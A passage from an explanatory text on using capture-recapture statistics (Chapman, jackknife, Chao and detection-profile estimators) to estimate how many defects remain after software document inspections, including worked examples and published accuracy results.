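One workable test for a match is whether a single correction would settle both reports. A rule for lost books would settle A's report but only half of B's, so B has reported two omissions, one of which A also reported. The moderator still has to decide how large a single correction may be, since "add a chapter on exceptional cases" would settle nearly every omission. The moderator should decide this before anyone calculates an estimate, or they may be tempted to choose the answer that looks better. If some matches remain doubtful, calculating the estimate with and without them shows how much it depends on them.

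For released software, the Microsoft article suggests looking for bugs that outside researchers found and that affected version 1.0 but not version 2.0. The article counts such a bug as shared if a code change removed it, even if the change was unrelated. The overlap then includes bugs that the company's engineers never found, which makes the estimate too low.

### When the lists have nothing in common

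If A's 20 defects and B's 16 are all different, the basic formula divides by zero. Chapman's version gives 21 × 17 / 1 − 1 = 356 defects, of which 320 remain undetected. Rudner instead treats an overlap of zero as one half, which gives 640 defects in total. With one shared defect, Chapman's estimate would be 177.5.

If the assumptions hold, the urn calculation shows that two lists of this length with no overlap rule out totals below about 105 but set no upper limit. A manager could reasonably conclude that many defects remain, but not that the number is close to 320.

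When two reviewers' lists share no defects, Chapman's estimate depends only on the lengths of the lists, so short lists give a small remainder however many defects the reviewers missed. For example, if two reviewers skim the document and report one defect each, with no match, the estimated total is 3 and the remainder is 1. Disjoint lists were common at Lucent, where an average inspection found only three or four defects, so Chapman's formula would have produced many small estimates there.

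The formula also gives a misleading result when one list contains the other. If B finds only 3 defects and all of them are on A's list of 20, both versions of the formula estimate that none remain. But 3 defects are little evidence of A's detection rate, so the 95% interval for the total extends to 65, and as many as 45 defects could remain.

### From seeded errors to design inspections

Software engineers first used this arithmetic with errors they had planted. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed the technique in the early 1970s, and the US National Bureau of Standards describes it based on his 1972 report. Someone inserts S known errors into a program. Testers then find K of these and I of the program's own errors. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the program originally had about I × S / K errors.

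Seeding replaces A's list with defects that an organiser deliberately adds to the document. Suppose the organiser adds 20 defects, and one reviewer finds 8 of them and 8 of the document's own. The reviewer has found 40% of the seeded defects, so presumably also 40% of the document's own, which would mean it had 20 and 12 remain. The numbers are the same as in the two-reviewer example, except that the organiser must subtract the 20 seeded defects from the estimated total of 40. Seeding needs only one reviewer, and matching is easier because the organiser knows what was added and where.

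Mills also gave a formula for how confident testers can be once they have found all S seeded errors. If they have found no more than E other errors, their confidence that the program had at most E of its own is S / (S + E + 1). With 99 seeded errors and no others found, they can be 99% confident that the program had none of its own. With 9 seeded errors and no more than 10 others found, they can be only 45% confident that it had at most 10. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*, later showed how to calculate correct confidence limits for Mills's method.

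The estimate assumes that seeded defects are as hard to find as real ones. Farr considers this impossible to check, especially late in development, when only subtle defects are left. If the seeded defects are easier to find, the estimate is too low. Suppose the reviewer in the example finds 40% of the seeded defects but only 25% of the real ones. The 8 real defects found then come from a total of 32, so 24 remain instead of the estimated 12.

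The National Bureau of Standards reports a suggestion to alter randomly chosen lines of code. This may imitate coding slips, but it is less suited to omissions in requirements. An organiser can delete a rule from a document, but the author had thought of that rule, and other passages may still refer to it. More than half of the missing requirements that Lauesen and Vinter traced concerned needs that nobody had recognised.

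Using a second tester removes the need to seed artificial errors, because the errors the first tester finds serve as the marked group. Accounts differ on who suggested this. Bahr (1980), in *A Study of Factors Affecting Software Testing Performance*, cites a 1973 analysis by Basin for both the seeded-error version of the method and the version with two independent testers. Rudner attributes the two-tester version to M. Hyman, while Farr attributes it to Rudner and describes Basin's work as a form of seeding.

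The two-tester version only partly avoids the problem of unrealistic errors, although Farr thought it solved the problem. The errors on the first tester's list are real, but they are the ones that tester found, so they are probably easier to find than the rest. The second tester's success with them can therefore be as misleading as success with seeded errors.

Farr's main objection was the cost, because few organisations could afford two teams to test the same program, and projects that fell behind usually made up the time by cutting back on testing. Rudner argued that if the program needs thorough debugging anyway, the only extra work is finding some errors twice, about 13 in the plan for 150 errors. Inspections add even less work, because they usually have several reviewers already and the organisation only has to keep their separate lists and match them.

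Eick, Loader and colleagues at Bell Labs introduced the method to inspections of requirements and designs in *Estimating Software Fault Content Before Coding* (1992). In *Assessing software designs using capture-recapture methods* (1993), Vander Wiel and Votta acknowledged that the assumptions behind the wildlife methods do not match design reviews, and used simulations to study the consequences. The Bell Labs inspections could not show how accurate the estimates were because, as El-Emam and Laitenberger point out, nobody knew how many defects the documents contained.

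## Estimating the remainder from several reviewers

Many inspections have more than two reviewers. Briand and colleagues cite a field study with three or four reviewers per inspection and an analysis in which the best team size was three to five people. Applying the two-reviewer formula to each pair of lists would give several different estimates, so the usual methods use all the lists at once.

To do this, the moderator draws up a table with a row for each defect and a column for each reviewer. A 1 means that the reviewer found the defect and a 0 means that the reviewer missed it. For the library's lending system, a few rows might look like this:

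| Defect | A | B | C | D | E | Reviewers who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two different loan periods | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| No rule for renewing a loan | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| No rule for lost books | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| No rule for members who move away | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The real table would lack the last row, because nobody records a defect that all five reviewers missed. The task is to estimate how many such rows are missing.

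Suppose five reviewers check a longer document and together find 30 defects. Twelve defects appear on only one list, 8 on two, 5 on three, 3 on four and 2 on all five. The lists contain 65 entries in total, or 13 per reviewer on average.

### Four models

An estimate needs an assumption about what makes a 1 in the table more or less likely. The standard set of assumptions comes from Otis, Burnham and colleagues (1978), in *Statistical Inference from Capture Data on Closed Animal Populations*, a monograph for biologists who trap small mammals on several successive days. In an inspection, each reviewer takes the place of one day of trapping. Four of their models suit inspections:

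| Model | What may vary | A reviewer's chance of finding a defect |
|---|---|---|
| M0 | Nothing | The same for every reviewer and every defect |
| Mt | Reviewers | Depends only on the reviewer |
| Mh | Defects | Depends only on the defect |
| Mth | Both | A value for the reviewer times a value for the defect |

The t stands for time, since on a rainy day animals may stay in their nests and few enter the traps. The h stands for heterogeneity. Mth comes closest to a real inspection, but Briand and colleagues point out that it still assumes a good reviewer is better at finding every defect by the same proportion. It cannot represent a specialist who finds the security problems everyone else misses but overlooks half the contradictions.

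Otis and colleagues also had models for animals that change their behaviour after being caught. In one of their examples, a deer mouse had an estimated 9% chance of entering a trap on a given night if it had never been in one, and a 23% chance if it had. Estimates from these models depend on the order of the trapping days. Reviewers who work separately have no meaningful order, so Briand and colleagues left these models out. When reviewers work separately, one reviewer finding a defect also doesn't change the chance that another will find it.

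The biologists recommended at least five days of trapping. Many inspections have fewer reviewers than that.

### What M0 makes of the lists

Under M0, if the document contains N defects, each reviewer has a 13/N chance of finding any one of them. All five then miss a given defect with probability (1 − 13/N)⁵. The estimate is, to a close approximation, the N at which the expected number of different defects on the lists equals the 30 actually found:

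N × [1 − (1 − 13/N)⁵] = 30

The solution is about 32.5. Each reviewer then finds 40% of the defects, all five miss about 8%, and 2.5 remain.

Mt replaces the fifth power with the product of the five reviewers' separate chances of missing a defect. With two reviewers, it gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. If the five reviewers had found 19, 16, 13, 10 and 7 defects instead of 13 each, Mt would estimate the total at 32.1, so differences between the reviewers barely change the estimate here.

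Differences between the defects matter more, and the lists give a sign of them:

| Number of reviewers who found the defect | Defects in the example | Defects expected under M0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unknown | 2.5 |
| 1 | 12 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 8 | 11.2 |
| 3 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.3 |

M0 predicts too few defects found by only one reviewer and too few found by every reviewer. A mixture of obvious and obscure defects would produce this pattern.

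### Why unequal defects make the estimate too low

Suppose a document has 20 easy defects, which each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones, which each reviewer has a 10% chance of finding. On average, a reviewer finds 12 easy defects and 2 hard ones. Five reviewers together find nearly all the easy defects but only about 8 of the hard ones, 28 in total. From these lists, M0 would estimate that the document contains 29 defects, which leaves 1 undetected, when 12 actually remain.

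The easy defects account for 60 of the 70 entries on the reviewers' lists and almost all the overlap between them. The 12 hard defects that every reviewer missed add to neither the entries nor the overlap.

For two reviewers of equal ability, the estimate is roughly the true total divided by 1 + CV², where CV is the coefficient of variation of the defects' detection chances (their standard deviation divided by their mean). In the document with 20 easy and 20 hard defects, the mean is 0.35, the standard deviation is 0.25 and CV² is 0.51, so two reviewers would estimate about 26 defects instead of 40. El-Emam and Laitenberger also simulated a more extreme mixture, in which two-thirds of the defects were nine times as hard to find as the rest. Its CV is 1.03, which would cut the estimate to about half the true total.

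More reviewers reduce the error because they find some of the hard defects, but they don't help with defects that none of them can find. Otis and colleagues call animals that almost never enter a trap nearly "invisible" to any method based on marking.

### The jackknife

Mh allows every defect its own detection chance, so it has one unknown number for every defect, including those nobody found. That is far too many to estimate from the lists. Otis and colleagues recount that Burnham first assumed the chances followed a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The resulting estimates were poor, so Burnham looked for a method that would not require a particular distribution. Burnham and Overton (1978), in *Estimation of the size of a closed population when capture probabilities vary*, based this method on the jackknife, a general technique that reduces the bias of an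 estimate by measuring how the estimate changes when some of the data are left out.

The five reviewers found 30 defects, which underestimates the total if any remain. Leaving out one reviewer loses the singletons on that reviewer's list, the defects no one else found. There are 12 singletons, so the average loss is 12/5, or 2.4, and four reviewers would have found 27.6 defects on average. The first-order jackknife assumes that the number of undetected defects is inversely proportional to the number of reviewers, so it is a/5 with five reviewers and a/4 with four. The difference, a/20, must equal 2.4, so a = 48. The estimate is therefore 48/5, or 9.6, undetected defects and 39.6 in total.

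For t reviewers who find D different defects, of which f₁ are singletons, the formula is:

D + f₁ × (t − 1)/t

The second-order jackknife also leaves out reviewers two at a time. This loses an average of 4.8 singletons and 0.8 of the defects that only those two reviewers found, so three reviewers would have found 24.4 defects. The method now has three points, 24.4, 27.6 and 30, and fits a more flexible curve in which the number undetected is a/t + b/t². Extended to an unlimited number of reviewers, the curve reaches 43.2. With f₂ for the number of defects that exactly two reviewers found, the formula is:

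D + f₁ × (2t − 3)/t − f₂ × (t − 2)²/(t(t − 1))

The jackknife doesn't assume a distribution of difficulty, but it does assume how quickly additional reviewers would find the remaining defects. If all defects were equally hard, each new reviewer would find the same fraction of those left, and with enough reviewers the remainder would shrink faster than the jackknife assumes. In a document that fits M0 exactly, with 32.5 defects and reviewers who each find 40%, the first-order jackknife gives 36.7. In the document with 20 easy and 20 hard defects, it gives 34.5 and the second-order version gives 36.6, both below the true 40.

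Otis and colleagues simulated five days of trapping in two populations of 400 animals and found that the method overestimated one and underestimated the other. The average estimate was 460 when the animals' daily chances of capture ranged from 10% to 30%, and 331 when half the animals had a 5% chance and the rest had 15% or 50%. The method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true number in 40% of the trials with the first population and 18% with the second.

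The jackknife also requires a choice of order, which can matter as much as the data. Burnham proposed testing successive orders and stopping when the next one no longer changes the estimate significantly. Otis and colleagues applied these tests to an experiment in Edinburgh, where an observer recorded passing taxis on ten days and saw 283 of the city's 420. The jackknife estimates for orders one to five were 411, 467, 495, 517 and 540. The tests led to an estimate of 471, which was 12% too high, although the first-order estimate was only 9 taxis short. M0 would have given about 369.

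Despite these faults, the jackknife for Mh became the usual choice for inspections. Most of the evaluations that Petersson and colleagues reviewed recommended it.

### Chao's lower bound

The statistician Anne Chao's 1987 estimator for Mh takes a different approach. Briand and colleagues describe it as designed for studies in which many animals are caught only once or twice. It uses the number caught once and the number caught twice to estimate how many were never caught.

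If each reviewer finds a defect with probability p, the odds of detection are p/(1 − p). When five reviewers look for many such defects, the number that exactly two reviewers find should be 2 × odds × the number that only one finds. The number that only one finds should be 5 × odds × the number that nobody finds. In the example, two reviewers found 8 defects and only one found 12, so 8 = 2 × odds × 12 and the odds are 1/3. Then 12 = 5 × 1/3 × the number nobody found, which gives an estimated 7.2 undetected defects. Adding the 30 defects that were found gives a total of 37.2.

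The calculation so far assumes that all defects are equally hard to find. If they differ, the ones nobody found are on average harder to find than the singletons, so their odds of detection are lower than 1/3. If those odds were only 1/6, 12 singletons would imply 14.4 undetected defects instead of 7.2. Differences in difficulty can only raise the true remainder above Chao's figure, so the estimate is a lower bound. The bound holds only on average, because a chance excess of singletons can push a single estimate above the true total. It also assumes that the reviewers are equally good and do not influence each other.

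For t reviewers, the formula is:

D + (t − 1)/t × f₁²/(2 × f₂)

Many users omit the factor (t − 1)/t, which makes little difference with many trapping days but raises the estimate from 37.2 to 39 with five reviewers. Another version corrects for small samples by replacing f₁²/(2 × f₂) with f₁ × (f₁ − 1)/(2 × (f₂ + 1)), which also works when f₂ is zero. Without the factor (t − 1)/t, this version gives 37.3.

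With only two reviewers, the factor is 1/2, and leaving it out inflates the estimate considerably. For the two reviewers who listed 20 and 16 defects, Chao's formula gives 40.5 with the factor and 53 without it, compared with the Lincoln-Petersen estimate of 40. El-Emam and Laitenberger note that Chao tested the estimator on simulated populations of 200 to 400 animals with at least five days of trapping, which is very different from a small inspection.

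In the document with 20 easy and 20 hard defects, Chao's estimator gives 32 or 33, depending on the version. That is closer to the true total of 40 than M0's 29, but a manager who took it as the most likely total would expect 4 or 5 more defects when 12 remained.

The example with 30 defects now has these estimates:

| Method | Estimated total | Estimated remainder |
|---|---|---|
| M0 | 32.5 | 2.5 |
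| Chao's estimator, depending on the version | 37.2 to 39 | 7.2 to 9 |
| First-order jackknife | 39.6 | 9.6 |
| Second-order jackknife | 43.2 | 13.2 |

Depending on the method, the same five lists give estimates of 2 to 13 missing defects. M0 is the least credible because it fits the lists badly, but the other methods' estimates still differ by a factor of nearly two.

Both the jackknife and Chao's estimator are sensitive to mistakes in matching reports because they depend heavily on the number of singletons. If two of the 12 singletons turn out to be the same defect described in different words, the lists contain 29 defects, with 10 singletons and 9 found by exactly two reviewers. The second-order jackknife estimate then drops from 43.2 to about 39, and the estimated remainder drops from 13 to 10.

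### Sorting the defects into classes

Another way to deal with unequal defects is to divide them into classes of similar difficulty, estimate each class separately and add the results. Vander Wiel and Votta tried this in 1993 simulations with five reviewers and 100 defects. According to Briand and colleagues, the estimate based on Mt, which ignores differences between defects, was more accurate than the one based on Mh, which allows for them, and grouping the defects improved the Mt estimate further.

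In a real inspection, unlike in a simulation, no one knows which defects are hard to find. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam (1995), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, proposed using the reviewers' lists to sort the defects into two classes. Their "percentage filter" puts defects in one class if more than a chosen share of the reviewers found them, and the rest in the other. Their "extreme filter" separates defects that only one reviewer found from all the others.

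In the example, the 20 defects that one or two reviewers found could form a harder class, and the 10 that at least three found could form an easier one. M0 then estimates 33.1 defects in the harder class and barely more than 10 in the easier one, for a total of 43.1 instead of 32.5. If the harder class contained only the 12 singletons, however, there would be no overlap between reviewers in that class, and M0's estimate for it would have no upper limit. Any method that separates out the singletons therefore needs another way to estimate how many similar defects remain, such as a factor based on experience.

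Sorting by outcome also misclassifies some defects, because some singletons are easy defects that most reviewers happened to miss. Putting them in the harder class makes that class look harder than it is. If a document had 32.5 equally hard defects and each reviewer found 40% of them, the same division would raise M0's estimate from the correct 32.5 to about 37.

Wohlin and colleagues tested their filters on a text with 38 spelling and grammar mistakes rather than on a software document. Briand and colleagues report that the estimates were too low without a filter. They were closer to the true number but still too low with a percentage filter set at 40%, and too high with the extreme filter. Runeson and Wohlin (1998), in *An Experimental Evaluation of an Experience-Based Capture-Recapture Method in Software Code Inspections*, then used experience to set the values for the extreme filter.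 In their experiment with C programs, this gave significantly better estimates than maximum likelihood, the standard statistical technique behind the M0 and Mt estimates. To do the same, an organisation needs records of earlier inspections for which the true number of defects eventually became known.

### Extending a curve

In *Defect content estimations from review data*, Wohlin and Runeson (1998) proposed estimating the total number of defects without a capture-recapture model. Their better method, the detection profile method, counts how many reviewers found each defect and numbers the defects in order, from those found by the most reviewers to those found by only one. It then fits a curve to the counts that falls by a constant percentage from one defect to the next. The estimated total is the last defect number at which the curve is at least 0.5.

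In the example, the 30 counts range from 5, which occurs twice, to 1, which occurs twelve times. The fitted curve starts near 4.5, drops by about 6% per defect and stays at or above 0.5 through the 36th defect, which implies that 6 defects are missing. The method is appealing because anyone can see on a graph where the estimate comes from. But the 0.5 cutoff for "found by nobody" is only a convention, and a cutoff of 0.25 would give a total of 47 defects instead of 36 from the same curve.

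*A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method* (Briand, El Emam and Freimut, 1998) reports that in Wohlin and Runeson's own test, the method had a smaller average error and a smaller spread than the maximum-likelihood estimate under Mt, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Briand and colleagues also show how the method can fail. In one inspection of a NASA document with 15 defects, five reviewers found 13, and at least two of them found each one, which suggests that few defects remain. But the fitted curve was still well above 1 at the 13th defect and reached 0.5 only around the 28th, which implies 15 missing defects when there were only 2. They therefore recommend fitting a straight line unless the defects found by exactly one reviewer outnumber those found by two, those found by two outnumber those found by three, and so on.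 In their comparison, even the improved method was not much better than capture-recapture.

### Different totals behind the same lists

Each method extends the pattern in the reviewers' lists to defects that are not on them. Even a large amount of data may not show which extension is right, as the following two documents illustrate. Each document has three kinds of defect, and the percentages are every reviewer's chance of finding a defect of that kind.

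| | Document with 40 defects | Document with 55 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Hard defects | 26 at 18% | 30 at 5% |
| Medium defects | 12 at 53% | 21 at 37% |
| Easy defects | 2 at 91% | 4 at 85% |
| Expected on one of five lists | 12.1 | 12.2 |
| Expected on two lists | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Expected on three lists | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Expected on four lists | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Expected on all five lists | 1.8 | 1.9 |
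| Expected on no list | 9.9 | 25.3 |

Rounded to whole numbers, both documents produce the example's counts of 12, 8, 5, 3 and 2. But 10 defects remain undetected in one document and 25 in the other, and 25 is nearly twice the highest estimate so far. Any larger total can also match these counts if the hard defects are more numerous and even harder to find.

A quantity is non-identifiable if different values of it lead to the same expected data. Huggins (2001), in *A note on the difficulties associated with the analysis of capture-recapture experiments*, concluded that the size of a population with unequal capture chances is non-identifiable unless one imposes further conditions. Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that this is a serious problem in practice, because reasonable models can predict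 almost the same observations from populations of very different sizes, and even very large samples can't show which model is right.

Setting aside the animals that are practically impossible to catch and estimating only the rest doesn't always help. *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) gives an example in which every animal has at least a 5% chance of being caught at some point during six days of trapping. Two different distributions of capture chances lead to identical expected data, but for every 100 animals seen, one implies 15 unseen and the other 22.

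The gap can be much wider. In Link's second example, animals are trapped over five days, and their chances of capture follow a curve from one of two standard families, the beta or the logit-normal. The expected data from the two curves differ so little that only an enormous sample could separate them. Yet for every 100 animals seen, the logit-normal curve implies 83 unseen and the beta curve 156. The data determine the total if the family is known, but a biologist rarely has grounds for choosing between the families, and neither does a manager with five lists of defects.

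Adding reviewers of the same kind helps only gradually. If ten reviewers instead of five checked the two documents in the table, they would find about 36 defects in the first and 37 in the second, leaving about 4 and 18. The first would have about 8 singletons and 8 defects on two lists, the second about 11 and 5. These differences correctly suggest that more defects remain in the second document, but in a single document they could easily be due to chance. Even if the counts did distinguish the two documents, other distributions could fit the counts equally well. Link constructed two distributions that give the same expected data for any number of trapping days up to nine, yet after nine days one implies 11 unseen animals per 100 seen and the other 19.

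Some statisticians disputed the scope of Link's conclusion. Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006), in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*, gave a general criterion for when such models are identifiable. Farcomeni and Tardella (2009), in *Identifiability of Population Size from Capture-Recapture Data with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities*, argued that the problem disappears if the analysis uses the complete likelihood, which includes the unknown population size, instead of only the pattern among the animals seen. But in a later paper, *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (2012), they showed that the resulting estimate of the undetected share approaches the highest lower bound the data can support. In the example, the smallest total that reproduces all five counts exactly is about 39, slightly above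 Chao's 37.2, which uses only two of them. A manager can conclude that around 9 or more defects probably remain, if the counts are close to their expected values, but cannot tell whether the number is 10 or 25.

To narrow this down, the manager needs information from outside the lists. *Empirical Interval Estimates for the Defect Content After an Inspection* (Padberg) uses data from past inspections of comparable documents whose defects have since become known. The method selects totals for which the new inspection would resemble the earlier ones in the share of defects found and in how much the reviewers differed. It gives a range, with an indication of how reliable the range is. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how comparable the documents are, and if some defects in the earlier documents were never discovered, the new estimate will tend to leave out similar ones.

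## How accurate the estimates were when the truth was known

Inspectors can produce the same lists of defects for documents with very different numbers of defects, so researchers can't tell from the lists alone which estimate to trust. They can, however, test the methods on documents whose defects they already know. In the most detailed test of this kind, Briand and colleagues compared six estimators on requirements documents that NASA professionals had inspected.

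### Professionals at NASA

The inspections came from two experiments that other researchers ran in 1994 and 1995 to compare ways of reading a document, with 12 professionals in the first and 14 in the second. Briand and colleagues used only the sessions in which the reviewers read in their usual way. The four documents were 16 to 27 pages long. The experimenters reworded some sentences between experiments, so Briand and colleagues counted eight document versions, each with 15 to 29 known defects and six to eight reviewers.

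To find out how much the number of reviewers matters, Briand and colleagues formed every possible smaller group from the reviewers of each version. Six reviewers, for example, make 20 different groups of three. This gave 139 pairs, 211 groups of three and 195 groups of four, and they compared each group's estimates with the true total. These counts overstate the amount of independent evidence, because the groups share members and all come from the same eight versions. The researchers therefore used only one figure per version in their significance tests.

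Most estimates were too low. With two reviewers, the median relative error was −36% for M0, which treats all reviewers and defects as equal, −45% for the maximum-likelihood estimate under Mt, which lets reviewers differ, and −52% for the jackknife. About one pair in five had no defects in common, and the same problem led the Lucent experimenters to give up the method. With three reviewers, the jackknife's median error was still −27%. With that error, the estimate for a document with 30 defects would be about 22, so if the reviewers had found 18, a manager would expect about 4 more when 12 remained.

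Briand and colleagues considered a median error of more than 20% in either direction too large for practical use, though they called this limit somewhat subjective. They also ruled out estimators that occasionally produced extreme values. By these standards, no estimator was acceptable with fewer than four reviewers. They mention a study by Miller in which some estimators worked reasonably well with three, so the minimum may depend on the inspection.

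With four or more reviewers, the estimators that allow for defects of unequal difficulty had median errors between 5% and 16%. These figures understate the error for any one document, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out in a median over all eight versions. When Briand and colleagues took the median error for each version and ignored its sign, the jackknife was off by about 25% on average with four reviewers and about 15% with five. The percentage error in the number of remaining defects is even larger.

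They also removed defects at random to simulate documents with as few as 6. The median error changed little above 12 defects, but the largest simulated document had only 24, so we can't tell from this whether the same holds for documents with hundreds.

Runeson and Wohlin's experiment with C programs was the one clear exception to the pattern of low estimates. The estimates under Mt were consistently too high, which Runeson and Wohlin attributed to the reviewers having already found nearly all the defects.

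The NASA data were also cleaner than data from an ordinary inspection, because they included only known defects, so false reports could not distort the estimates. In practice, mistakes in preparing the lists would add to the errors measured here.

### Why they recommended the jackknife

With few reviewers, some of Chao's estimators had median errors closer to zero than the jackknife's, but their estimates were occasionally far too high. With three reviewers, the worst estimate was 15 times the true number of defects.

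Chao's formula for defects of unequal difficulty is sensitive to small changes in the number of defects that exactly two reviewers found, because it divides by that number. Suppose four reviewers find 12 defects that only one of them reported and 2 that exactly two reported. Chao's formula then estimates 27 undetected defects. If only 1 defect was reported by exactly two reviewers, the estimate doubles to 54. The first-order jackknife estimates 9 in both cases, because the only defect count it uses is the number reported by a single reviewer.

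If no defect appears on exactly two lists, the basic version of Chao's formula gives no estimate. This happened in about 4% of the groups with four or more reviewers, and in 20% of the simulated inspections in which four reviewers checked a document with fewer than 12 defects. The jackknife never failed for the groups, and it failed in about 1% of the simulated inspections.

With four reviewers, Briand and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the jackknife and Chao's estimator for unequal defects, so they recommended the one that was less likely to fail or give a very inaccurate estimate. With five, they considered either acceptable. Also allowing for differences between reviewers did not significantly improve the estimates. They thought this might be because the NASA reviewers were all experienced, and that a team with beginners might need the more general model.

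The jackknife is stable, but with two reviewers its estimate can never exceed one and a half times the number of defects found, because it adds at most half the singletons to that number. If two reviewers find 12 of 30 defects, the highest possible estimate is 18. When two reviewers miss most of the defects, the estimate will almost inevitably be too low.

Another way to avoid extreme values is to switch between methods. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* tested a procedure that chooses between capture-recapture and a curve fitted to the counts. On real inspection data, the procedure was as accurate as either method alone and produced no extreme errors.

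### Learning from past inspections

An organisation whose past estimates were typically 30% too low could correct for this by dividing each new estimate by 0.7. Briand and colleagues tested this kind of calibration for groups of two and three reviewers. They corrected the estimates for each document using the median error on the other documents.

The overall median error moved close to zero, but the estimates for individual documents did not become reliable. For example, if two documents contain 30 defects each and the estimates are 15 and 27, the errors are −50% and −10%, or −30% on average. Dividing both estimates by 0.7 gives about 21 and 39, which removes the average error but leaves the first estimate 29% too low and makes the second 29% too high.

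Calibration also magnifies random variation, because it multiplies every estimate by the same factor. For pairs of reviewers, it nearly quadrupled the variance of the jackknife estimates. A more biased estimator needs a larger factor, which increases the variance more. Briand and colleagues concluded that simple calibration does not work.

Padberg's method makes fuller use of past inspections. A simplified version uses only their detection rates. If inspections of comparable documents found between 50% and 75% of the defects, a new document in which inspectors found 30 defects probably contained between 40 and 60. Padberg reports that the full method clearly outperformed existing ones on a known set of inspection data.

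This result is promising, but it comes from one dataset. A company that has just written its first specification for a new kind of system also has no comparable inspections to learn from, though it may need an estimate more than others do.

### Deciding whether to inspect again

A manager usually wants an estimate to decide whether to pass a document on or have it reinspected, which means rereading all of it for missed defects. El-Emam and Laitenberger found little evidence that organisations did this systematically. In a survey at Hewlett-Packard, more than half the respondents had never reinspected anything. At AT&T, some program modules were not reinspected even though the inspection data indicated a need for it.

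El-Emam and Laitenberger argued that researchers should judge an estimate by whether it leads to the correct decision. They assumed that an organisation sets a minimum detection rate. A document passes if its estimated detection rate, the number of defects found divided by the estimated total, reaches that minimum. They used two minimums from a review of published inspection results, 57% (the average rate for code inspections) and 70% (the most likely value).

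A poor estimate can lead to the correct decision if the true detection rate is far enough from the minimum. The table applies the 57% minimum to three possible inspections of a document with 40 defects.

| Defects found | Estimated total | Relative error | True detection rate | Estimated detection rate | Decision from the estimate | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 34 | −15% | 75% | 88% | Pass | Pass |
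| 12 | 24 | −40% | 30% | 50% | Reinspect | Reinspect |
| 20 | 32 | −20% | 50% | 63% | Pass | Reinspect |

The estimate in the second row has twice the error of the one in the third, but it leads to the correct decision because the inspection was so poor that its estimated rate is below the minimum even when the number of defects is greatly underestimated. When the true rate is just below the minimum, a much smaller error can make the document pass.

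To test how often the decisions would be correct, El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated pairs of reviewers checking documents with 30 defects. They varied the proportion of hard defects, how much harder these were than the rest, and the skill of the two reviewers. This gave 48 settings, with 1,000 simulated inspections in each. They compared the decisions with the usual practice of never reinspecting.

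They recommended Chapman's version of the two-reviewer formula, which always produces an estimate. With the 57% minimum, it led to correct decisions more often than never reinspecting did in 39 of the 48 settings. The jackknife, usually recommended for larger groups, was useless here because its estimate for two reviewers can't exceed one and a half times the number of defects found. The estimated detection rate is therefore always at least 67%, so every document passes the 57% minimum.

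However, it is easy to do better than never reinspecting when most documents need reinspection. In one of the 39 settings counted as improvements, two skilled reviewers checked a document with 10 easy and 20 very hard defects. On average, they found about 12 of the 30, but Chapman's formula typically estimated a total of only 14. Decisions based on its estimates were correct in 19 of the 1,000 inspections, compared with 3 for passing every document and 997 for reinspecting every document.

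With the 57% minimum, decisions based on Chapman's formula were wrong more often than right in 29 of the 48 settings. They were correct at least 70% of the time in only eight settings, and in all eight, passing every document would have been correct at least as often. Results were better with the 70% minimum, where the decisions were correct at least 70% of the time in 16 settings.

El-Emam and Laitenberger acknowledged that when inspections in the simulation were poor and the estimates were too low on average, wider variation in the estimates often made the decisions more accurate. A reinspection took place only if an estimate was high enough by chance, and wider variation made that more common. They found it unsatisfying to rely on imprecision in this way, and noted that the accuracy was frequently below 70%.

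El-Emam and Laitenberger considered their conclusion about two reviewers inconsistent with the NASA results and attributed the difference to the wider range of conditions they had simulated. But the two studies also used different standards. Briand and colleagues wanted a reasonably accurate total, while El-Emam and Laitenberger wanted estimates that led to better decisions than never reinspecting. An estimator can improve those decisions even when its total is far off.

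Both studies also counted the two kinds of mistake equally. An unnecessary reinspection wastes some hours of reading. If a document passes when it should not, its defects reach the programmers, and Briand and colleagues recognised that this could do substantially more harm. Estimates that are usually too low tend to cause the second mistake.

### Defects that nobody planted

Walia and Carver tested the estimates on natural defects in students' requirements documents. They found that the estimates tended to be too low after a first inspection and too high after a second, but were still useful for deciding whether to reinspect.

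The estimates were too low after the first inspection and apparently too high after the second, which also makes them hard to calibrate. A correction that raised the first estimates would have made the second worse. Some of the overestimate may have come from real defects missing from the known total.

Walia and Carver (2009), in *Evaluating the effect of the number of naturally occurring faults*, again used requirements documents with an unknown number of natural defects. The estimates were generally too low but improved as the number of defects grew, and they could support correct decisions about whether to reinspect. In *The Effect of the Number of Defects on Estimates* (Walia and Carver, 2008), they put the minimum number of defects a document needs at between 10 and 23, depending on the estimator. A short or good document may well have fewer, and the manager can't check in advance because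 the number of defects is unknown.

*The effect of the number of inspectors on the defect estimates* (2008) also challenged the preference for the jackknife. It used data from 73 reviewers, far more than earlier studies, and found that estimators based on sample coverage suited inspections better. Coverage is the share of the total detection probability, summed over all defects, that belongs to the defects already found. A simple estimate of it is the share of list entries that are not singletons. In the earlier example of five reviewers with 30 defects between them, 12 of the 65 entries were singletons, so the coverage is about 82%. Dividing 30 by this gives roughly 37 defects, and a correction for unequal difficulty raises the total to about 42. That is between the first- and second-order jackknife estimates of 39.6 and 43.2, so the choice of estimator would have made little difference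 here.

### Asking the reviewers

The easiest alternative is to ask reviewers what share of the defects they think they found. If a reviewer has found 15 defects and guesses that this is 75% of them, the estimated total is 20. This method needs only one reviewer, and nobody has to match defect lists.

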